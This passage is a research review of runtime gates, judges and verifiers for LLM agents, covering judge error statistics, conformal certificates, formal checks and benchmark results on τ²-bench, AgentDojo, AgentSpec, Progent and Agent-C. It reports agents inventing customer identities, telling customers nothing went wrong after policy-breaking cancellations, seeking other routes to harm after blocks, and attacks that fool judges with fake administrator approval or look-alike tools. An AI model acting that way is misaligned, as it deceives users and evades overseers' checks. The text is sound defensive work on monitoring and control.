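Take an agent that proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 1% violate the policy. The judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 4% of good actions. On an average day:

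- 10 actions are violations, and $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ of them get through;
- 990 actions are good, and the gate blocks $990 \times 0.04 \approx 40$ of them.

About four out of five blocked actions are therefore good ones. Meanwhile, the misses accumulate. If they are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 violating attempts, about two days' worth, is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

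The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 20 are copies of one action and the judge always gives it the same verdict, the chance that any gets through stays at 5%. An agent that learns from each refusal may have a better than 64% chance.

The company can make the judge stricter, but the judge will then block more good actions. Ray uses a classical statistical result by Neyman and Pearson to define the best possible trade-off. The best rule divides each observation's probability among violations by its probability among good actions. It then blocks every action whose ratio is at or above a cut-off, chosen to give the acceptable miss rate. No other rule based on the same information can block fewer good actions at that miss rate, however many models or checks it combines.

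The exact trade-off depends on the judge. Suppose its risk scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for good actions and one for violations, far enough apart to produce the error rates above. Moving the cut-off then gives:

| Violations missed | Good actions blocked | Good actions blocked per day | Chance of a miss in 20 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 17 | 88% |
| 5% | 4% | 40 | 64% |
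| 1% | 14% | 141 | 18% |
| 0.25% | 28% | 275 | 5% |

To reduce the 64% to 5%, the company would have to accept nearly seven times as many false blocks.

Better information can improve the whole trade-off if the judge can use it. Ray presented each of 123 tool calls to a judge twice, with identical wording. The instruction came from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge given only the call could do no better than chance. With the source included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest.

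### A certificate that may require blocking everything

The company doesn't know its judge's true miss rate, but it can set the cut-off using past violations. Ray applies a statistical method called conformal risk control, which makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. It works like this:

1. Collect $n$ actions that are known to violate the policy and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose the acceptable probability $\delta$ that a task goes wrong, and the maximum number of actions in a task, $H$.
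3. Calculate $k = (n+1)\,\delta / H$, rounded down.
4. Block every action whose score is at least as high as the $k$-th lowest score in the collection.

With 99 past violations, single-action tasks and $\delta = 5\%$, $k$ is 5. If a new violation comes from the same source as the collected ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the violation has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the fifth-lowest collected score and getting through. For longer tasks, the method divides $\delta$ by $H$, because the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step.

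If $k$ is zero, the certificate is empty because the gate has no score to use as a cut-off and meets its target by blocking everything. With $\delta = 5\%$, avoiding this takes at least 19 known violations for a single-action task and 399 for a task of 20 actions. At ten violations a day, collecting 399 would take about 40 days, even if someone recognised every one. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing by $H$, but the recorded tasks must then be typical of future ones.

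Ray's tests show how restrictive the certificate can be with little data. They used 132 instructions, 35 of them violations, from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. With half the data for calibration and a 5% target, the method blocked every instruction with each of the 23 judges. At a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the good instructions. The judges scored bare instructions instead of full tool calls, so these rates don't carry over to a working gate.

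Even with enough data, the guarantee holds only on average over the collections the company might have drawn, so the cut-off set from one collection can perform worse. The guarantee also requires future violations to resemble past ones, and attackers have good reason to make them different. When Ray added a short note to the violating instructions claiming that an administrator had already approved them, the miss rate at a fixed cut-off rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

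If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\eta$ at any cut-off, the bound for a whole task becomes

$$\Pr(\text{violation in the task}) \leq \delta + H\eta$$

With 20 actions and an increase of 20 percentage points, $H\eta$ alone is 4. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the certificate guarantees nothing. The company could restore the guarantee with a stricter cut-off if it knew that $\eta$ was smaller than $\delta/H$, here a quarter of a percentage point. But testing attacks can only show that $\eta$ is at least a certain size.

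### Blocking changes what the agent does next

The calculations above assume that proposed actions come from a fixed list. In practice, when the gate refuses an action, the agent may give up, ask for help or look for another way to reach its goal.

Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate. If a gate blocks the first action, one system stops proposing violations, while the other may propose a new one. Preventing every violation takes one block in the first system and two in the second. A company cannot tell which kind of system it has from records of agents running without a gate, however many it collects, so it has to run the agent with the gate in place.

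Ray ran 389 tasks containing planted attacks, each with and without a gate. With one judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With a more lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent. Some of those attacks may be due to chance, because results varied between runs. Two runs of these tasks without a gate produced 45 and 38 successful attacks.

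A company could calculate a better policy if it could describe how the agent responds to a refusal, but nobody has such a description for a real agent. With one, the gate could weigh the risk of an action against what is likely to happen after a block. In an invented two-step example, Ray compared gates that all kept the risk of a violation to 5%. A gate that remembered the earlier proposal and its score blocked an average of 0.55 good actions per task, compared with 1.14 for a gate with a fixed cut-off.

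### What a model check proves

Engineers can also check the gate's design before building it. A model checker takes a description of a system's possible states and the steps between them, then follows every order of steps the description allows from the start, looking for a forbidden state. Wu and colleagues tested 200 races between requests or revocations, which sampled some of the possible timings. A model checker would also cover very rare orders, provided its description allows them.

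*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) applies this method to a design for agents in regulated fields, with doses of cancer drugs for children as the example. The design turns the policy into a grammar of permitted actions. While the model writes, software blocks any next piece of text that would break the grammar. Sharma described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying such states and steps. The checker generated 1,738 states, 324 of them distinct, up to a depth of eight steps, and found none with a non-compliant action.

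This proves that the model cannot reach a violation at the size checked, but a larger system still might. For example, if a payment model contains only two payments, the checker cannot find a fault that requires three. Sharma leaves a proof for systems of any size to future work. The check also covers only the model, so it cannot find mistakes that a programmer introduces when writing the actual program.

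"Non-compliant" has a limited meaning here too, because Sharma states that the grammar controls only the form of an action. If a harmful action has the right form, the system will let it through and record it as compliant. For example, a grammar could restrict a drug to permitted doses and still allow a permitted dose for the wrong child.

### Assumptions behind any guarantee

A proof about a gate applies to a real deployment only under certain assumptions. For the payment agent, they are:

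- **Complete mediation.** Every route to the money goes through the gate. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule about sending must cover them all.
- **A protected gate.** The agent cannot change the gate's program, counters or keys. If it could reset the daily total, the proof about the limit would be useless.
- **A correct policy.** The rules express what the company wants. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, report that when language models translated requirements into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.
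- **True evidence.** The supplier register and the record of the telephone call are accurate.
- **Working detectors.** The gate's checks recognise the faults they are meant to find, which 16 faults in Zabolotnii's independently written test escaped.
- **Faithful execution.** The bank carries out exactly the payment that the gate allowed, once.

These assumptions matter more for some rules than for others. Enforcing the daily limit requires no judgement about invoices, so a poor fraud detector cannot cause a breach. Enforcing a rule against paying fraudulent invoices depends on all the assumptions.

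Even with a flawless proof, a company that is 95% sure of each of the six assumptions can be sure only that the chance of all six holding is at least 70%. Their failures may not overlap, in which case the six 5% chances of failure add up to 30%.

### Is a conditional guarantee worth having?

One argument against formally verifying a gate is that attacks and accidents will happen where the proof's assumptions fail. Even if the proof about a daily limit is correct, someone may steal the bank credentials or use a forgotten interface to bypass the gate. Calling the gate "formally verified" could then do harm if managers respond by removing reviewers or giving the agent more dangerous work.

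The guarantee may also cover too little. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies, found that runtime guarantees apply only to single steps or short sequences, not to whole tasks. In one study they describe, a gate stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other ways to do harm. In most settings, the agents finished fewer than one task in 20 without a mistake or a violation. Dantas and colleagues caution that this result comes from a single study. Still, a proof that no payment broke a rule doesn't establish that a company's invoices were paid correctly.

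A guarantee doesn't weaken with repeated attempts. A judge that misses 5% of violations will probably let one through within 20 tries, while a correct counter blocks the thousandth attempt to exceed the limit as reliably as the first. The guarantee also holds if the company replaces the model or an attacker takes control of it, as long as the assumptions remain true. Checking an assumption about which systems hold the bank credentials is ordinary engineering work, whereas predicting everything a language model might propose is not feasible at present.

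The objections are strongest when a narrow proof is used to support a broad claim. The claim about the daily limit is narrow enough to be useful. If the gate works and nothing bypasses it, the company cannot lose more than 100,000 euros a day through the agent's payments. The company can also ask its bank to refuse payments above that daily total. The bank keeps its own count in a system the agent doesn't control, so its limit would still hold if the agent found a way around the gate.

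## Measured effects of running agents behind gates

Ray showed that a refusal can change what an agent proposes next, so researchers have to let the agent continue after a block to learn how gates affect finished work. Zabolotnii's constructed cases and Shajari's trading tests measured decisions, not finished work.

Several of the experiments use the 2024 benchmark τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench. The agent works for an airline or an online shop. It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end, the benchmark compares the database with the state a correct run would have produced.

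### Four gates for an airline agent

The airline tools in τ²-bench carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a ticket against policy, the tool reports no error and the agent may tell the customer that nothing went wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that such silent errors made up 78% of the failures of an agent based on the small model gpt-4o-mini.

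They put four gates in front of the tools. Each is a short program that reads the proposed call and the database, without using a language model:

- The cancellation gate checks the fare, the time since booking, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip.
- The baggage gate blocks changes that miscount the free bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
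- The read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent has not yet read in that session.

When a gate blocks a call, it returns the reason, and the agent can try something else. All 50 airline tasks ran several times with and without the gates:

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
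| gpt-4o-mini, replication | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The replication had three times as many runs, yet its interval is just as wide. More runs of the same 50 tasks cannot remove the uncertainty about how the gates would do on other tasks. The result for gpt-5.2 has not been replicated, and its interval nearly reaches zero. Although gpt-5.2 is a much stronger model, the gates still blocked calls in 43 of its 250 runs, and some of those blocks may have been mistaken.

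Consistency may matter more to a company than average performance. The share of tasks the small model solved in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate fired. On those 26 tasks, the small model's successes rose from 18 to 43 out of 130 runs. On the other 24, they rose from 56 to 62 out of 120, which could be chance. In one task, the customer lies about a booking to get it cancelled. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The gate reads the facts from the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect its decision.

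A block doesn't always help. In another task, the agent kept hitting the same refusal from the gate and failed all five runs. With gpt-5.2, results were worse than before on three tasks in which gates fired.

### One good gate and one bad one

Reddy and colleagues also compared the blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution avoids the call too. The audit covered the four gates and a fifth candidate, for basic economy fares, that they had left out of the main test. They also removed each gate in turn from the set of five:

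| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 |
| Read-first | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 |

They conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. Its perfect record supports this, but the removal test supports it only weakly. Removing the gate lowered the results by only 2 points, compared with a gain of 12 for the main suite, and changes this small are within the noise. Removing the passenger gate, which made no mistakes, seemingly improved the results by 4 points. Some gates may also have caught errors that a removed gate would have caught.

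Altogether, 63 of the 320 blocks, nearly one in five, stopped a call that the correct solution contains. Some of these mistakes are easy to recover from. For example, an agent blocked by the read-first gate can read the record and try again. But the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, and it was part of the suite that produced the overall gain. A suite can therefore improve results while containing a gate that does more harm than good.

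The gates failed open, meaning that if a gate's own program crashed, the call went through. This keeps programming errors from blocking good calls and is reasonable in a benchmark. If a gate in front of the payment agent had the same design, a thief would have a reason to look for an invoice that crashes it.

The results are also limited because Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the same policy that the tasks test and did not try the gates on new tasks. They did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Part of the gain may come from the explanation that accompanies a refusal, which identifies the rule the agent was about to break.

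### When the tool already checks

In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools check many conditions themselves. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a shipped order, it gets an error and the database does not change. Adding gates did not help in retail, where success went from 40 to 37 out of 64 runs. Most of that drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

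Another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gave a similar result. A gate that checked whether calls had the right form never fired in 200 tasks, and the success rate was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it. Most of the agents' mistakes were wrong sequences of calls, which such a gate cannot detect.

A gate helps by turning an error the agent would otherwise miss into a refusal it can react to. It adds little when the tool already refuses the action, because the agent gets the same information either way. A company should therefore start with the rules that nothing else enforces. For example, its bank will reject an account number with a missing digit but accept a correctly formatted payment to a thief, so a gate is more useful for stopping the second.

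The benefit also depends on how often the agent runs into such rules. On eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues selected for this kind of violation, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.4. They looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools and tasks likely to lead agents to break the policy but found none, so the positive result comes from a single airline benchmark.

### The verifier tax

The survey by Dantas and colleagues uses the term "verifier tax" for the finding mentioned earlier, that agents completed few tasks safely although a gate blocked most of their unsafe actions. The original paper gives a different picture from the survey, which is easy to read as evidence that gates lower task success.

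*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from the older τ-bench. It compared an agent working alone with one that planned first and then submitted each action to a verifier. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, and in the strictest version it also had the airline's or shop's rules. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the last one went through anyway.

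They counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no rule on the way:

| Model and tasks | Success, alone → with verifier | Safe success, alone → with verifier | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times as much |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
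| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Overall success barely changed. The only fall, 3.4 points for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, is within the stated margin of error. Sah and colleagues use "tax" mainly for the extra computation, shown in the last column. Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier did not fix this.

They attribute this to agents that cannot recover after a rejection. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, completed about 21% of the airline tasks in which something had blocked it. But across both models, the agents did poorly with or without rejections. Runs without any rejection or tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with rejections alone succeeded 18.7% of the time.

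The most common violation was inventing an identity. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Made-up identifiers accounted for over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the retail tasks.

The verifier had little chance of stopping them at the lookup, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer. The agent needs these searches to identify the customer. This probably helps explain why almost every run had a violation even though the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the forbidden proposals it was judged on. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing this part of the verifier with ordinary code that rejects any identifier that has not appeared earlier in the session, but they have not tested this.

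### Why one study found a gain and the other did not

These results probably differ because the gates block different kinds of violation. When an airline agent cancels the wrong ticket, the database ends up wrong and the task fails, so blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance to succeed. When an agent invents a customer's identity, the database can still end up exactly right, so blocking that step removes a success unless the agent finds a proper way to the same result. A gate can therefore raise or lower the score on the same benchmark, depending on whether the actions it blocks already lower the score.

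The checks also differed, because Reddy and colleagues used programs that read the database, while Sah and colleagues used a small language model to assess proposed calls. Letting a proposal through after the third rejection in a row mattered less than one might expect, since this happened in only 28 runs.

Neither team varied these factors one at a time, and the two teams used different models and versions of the benchmark. The comparison supports writing gates as code where the rule can be expressed in code, but not a general claim that gates improve or damage performance.

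### Rules in AgentSpec and Progent

Both airline studies used rules written for one benchmark. Two systems from 2025 offer general languages for such rules.

In AgentSpec, a rule consists of an event, some conditions and a response. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a parent who asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob. Bob is the parent's son, but a new colleague may have the same name. The rule fires before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user. Other possible responses are to stop, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model re-examine its plan.

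AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents using hand-written rules. It also prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of robot tasks and every traffic violation in a set of driving scenarios. The checks took milliseconds. Wang and colleagues chose previously described hazards, so these results show that the rules worked against known dangers.

Rules written by a language model left more gaps. For the robot tasks, OpenAI's o1 produced rules that were right in about 96% of the cases they flagged but missed 29% of the hazards. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. These rules would be useful to an engineer as drafts, but a company shouldn't deploy them without reviewing them first.

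Progent limits an agent to the tool calls that its current task needs. For example, a rule might allow a chat message only if the recipient is Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside, and proposes changes as the task goes on. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, then determines whether each change would allow any call that the old policy did not. If so, the change needs approval.

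Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested this on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of successful attacks was:

- 39.9% without protection;
- 2.5% with a policy that stayed fixed after the first draft;
- 1.0% when the system approved every change automatically;
- 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed extension.

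Progent formally guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but this guarantee has no practical effect if the system approves everything. The headline figure of 1.0% therefore measures how well a language model wrote the policies, and the first draft, kept fixed, had already stopped most of the attacks. On ASB, another set of attacks, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

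Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of the policy changes were extensions that would need approval, which suggests a manageable workload for the reviewer. However, Progent doesn't protect against attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as steering the agent towards a particular product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

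### Looking for an action that complies

Most of these gates refuse a call and leave the agent to reconsider. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still writing the call. Its rules can refer to the sequence of actions. For example, before the agent reads an order, it must have looked up the customer successfully, and the order must exist and belong to that customer.

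The process works as follows:

1. Agent-C reads the unfinished call as the model writes it.
2. It fetches any facts that the rule needs, such as the owner of the order.
3. A solver checks whether the call would break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far.
4. If it would, Agent-C goes back and has the model write that part again, with a penalty on the text that caused the violation.
5. This continues until the model produces a call that complies or runs out of attempts.

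Providers of closed models don't reveal enough about each word's probability for this, so with those models Agent-C requests a whole new call. In both cases the replacement comes from the agent's own model, not from a fixed list of safe actions.

On τ-bench tasks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rule compliance from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed in compliance with the policy from 71.8% to 75.2%. For GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and compliant task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. The 100% compliance follows from Agent-C's design, which allows no call that breaks an encoded rule. The task completion results are more informative because they show that the agents could still complete tasks under this restriction.

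Kamath and colleagues also ran competing systems. With the open model Qwen3-32B in the retail tasks, the share of tasks completed in compliance was:

| Protection | Compliant tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a guard based on a language model | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 53.3% |

DynaGuard cut the amount of properly finished work by more than half, which is better evidence that guards can reduce task success than anything in *The Verifier Tax*. The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain, because developers who test their own system against others may not get the best performance from the others. Still, the two systems with formal rules improved on the unprotected agent and the language-model guard did not, which fits the pattern in the airline studies.

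### Advice to plant operators

*ADMITBench* applies gates to industrial advice. A language model advises the operators of a chemical reactor or a distillation column, and the benchmark evaluates the proposed action afterwards. It does not intercept advice in a running plant. Evaluating only the diagnosis would miss cases where a model correctly recognises that a reactor is losing cooling but recommends a step that relies on a broken flow meter or exceeds the model's authority.

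The benchmark scores a recommendation only if it passes five hard gates: the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the model has interpreted the hazard correctly, the action is permitted, and its simulated consequences are acceptable. Recommendations that pass are ranked by a weighted score, in which the physical consequences count for 30%.

"Hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as correct answers when the situation calls for them. In one case on the distillation column, escalation is the only acceptable answer because the model lacks the authority to act. Benchmarks that reward only finished tasks can instead treat an agent as failing when it rightly waits for a person.

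The August 2026 release presents a method for measuring the quality of industrial advice but reports no results for any model. The same team wrote both plant descriptions, and the release has no separate set of unseen cases.

### Comparing the measurements

The main results are hard to put on one scale:

| Study | Violations | Finished work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini | 257 of 320 audited blocks correct | 29.6% → 42.0% | No extra model calls |
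| Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 94.1% of forbidden proposals stopped | 21.2% → 21.5% | 2.6 times the text |
| Wang and colleagues, coding agents | Over 90% of unsafe runs stopped | Not a headline result | Milliseconds per check |
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | Successful attacks 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | Approval for 6% of policy changes |
| Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Compliance 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2%, compliant only | Repeated attempts |

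The percentages in the second column refer to different things: blocks, proposals, runs, attacks and rule-following. Reddy and colleagues count a task as "finished work" if it ends with the right database, whereas Kamath and colleagues also require the agent to have followed the rules. Removing violations can therefore raise Kamath and colleagues' figure even if the agent solves no additional tasks.

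False refusals get the least attention. The airline audit shows what share of the blocks were wrong, but a company also needs to know what share of its good payments a gate would refuse. Calculating that share requires counting all good calls, including those the gate allowed. A stable task completion rate gives some reassurance, but an agent may still finish a task after several needless refusals.

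*SCOUT* (September 2026), the newest of these experiments, tests verifiers for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Some verifiers only read the record of a run, while others can use tools to examine the computer. The experiment measures, among other things, how often their verdicts match the correct labels. This helps in choosing a verifier, but one with accurate verdicts can still delay the work or leave the agent stuck.

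The delays also have different sources. A rule adds milliseconds and a second model doubles the text, and both are computing overhead. In the hospital example, most of the delay came from the queue for the clinician, and no figure in the table includes that kind of queue.

### What a field trial would have to measure

None of these experiments moved real money or changed a real booking. The customers in the airline and retail tests were programs, and the person who reviewed Progent's policies was checking permissions in a benchmark. These results cannot show how a tired reviewer would treat the hundredth request of the day, or whether staff would find a way around a gate that often blocks legitimate payments. *ADMITBench* lists alarm fatigue, automation bias and unwritten local knowledge among the questions that need studies with real operators.

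For the payment agent, the company could randomly assign invoices either to its current procedure or to the agent with its gates and reviewers. It would have to count wrong payments, late payments, good payments that the gates refused, and the time employees spent on reviews and phone calls. It could also plant faulty invoices, with the bank stopping any that got through, to find out what the reviewers miss. Adding a third group, in which the agent has reviewers but no gates, would show how much the gates contribute.

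Such a trial needs many invoices because serious mistakes are rare. Suppose the current procedure sends 0.5% of payments to the wrong account and the new one would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the company needs about 9,400 invoices in each group. At 200 invoices a day, filling both groups takes 94 working days. A mistake that happens once in 100,000 payments would probably not appear in the trial, even if it could cut off a hospital's oxygen.
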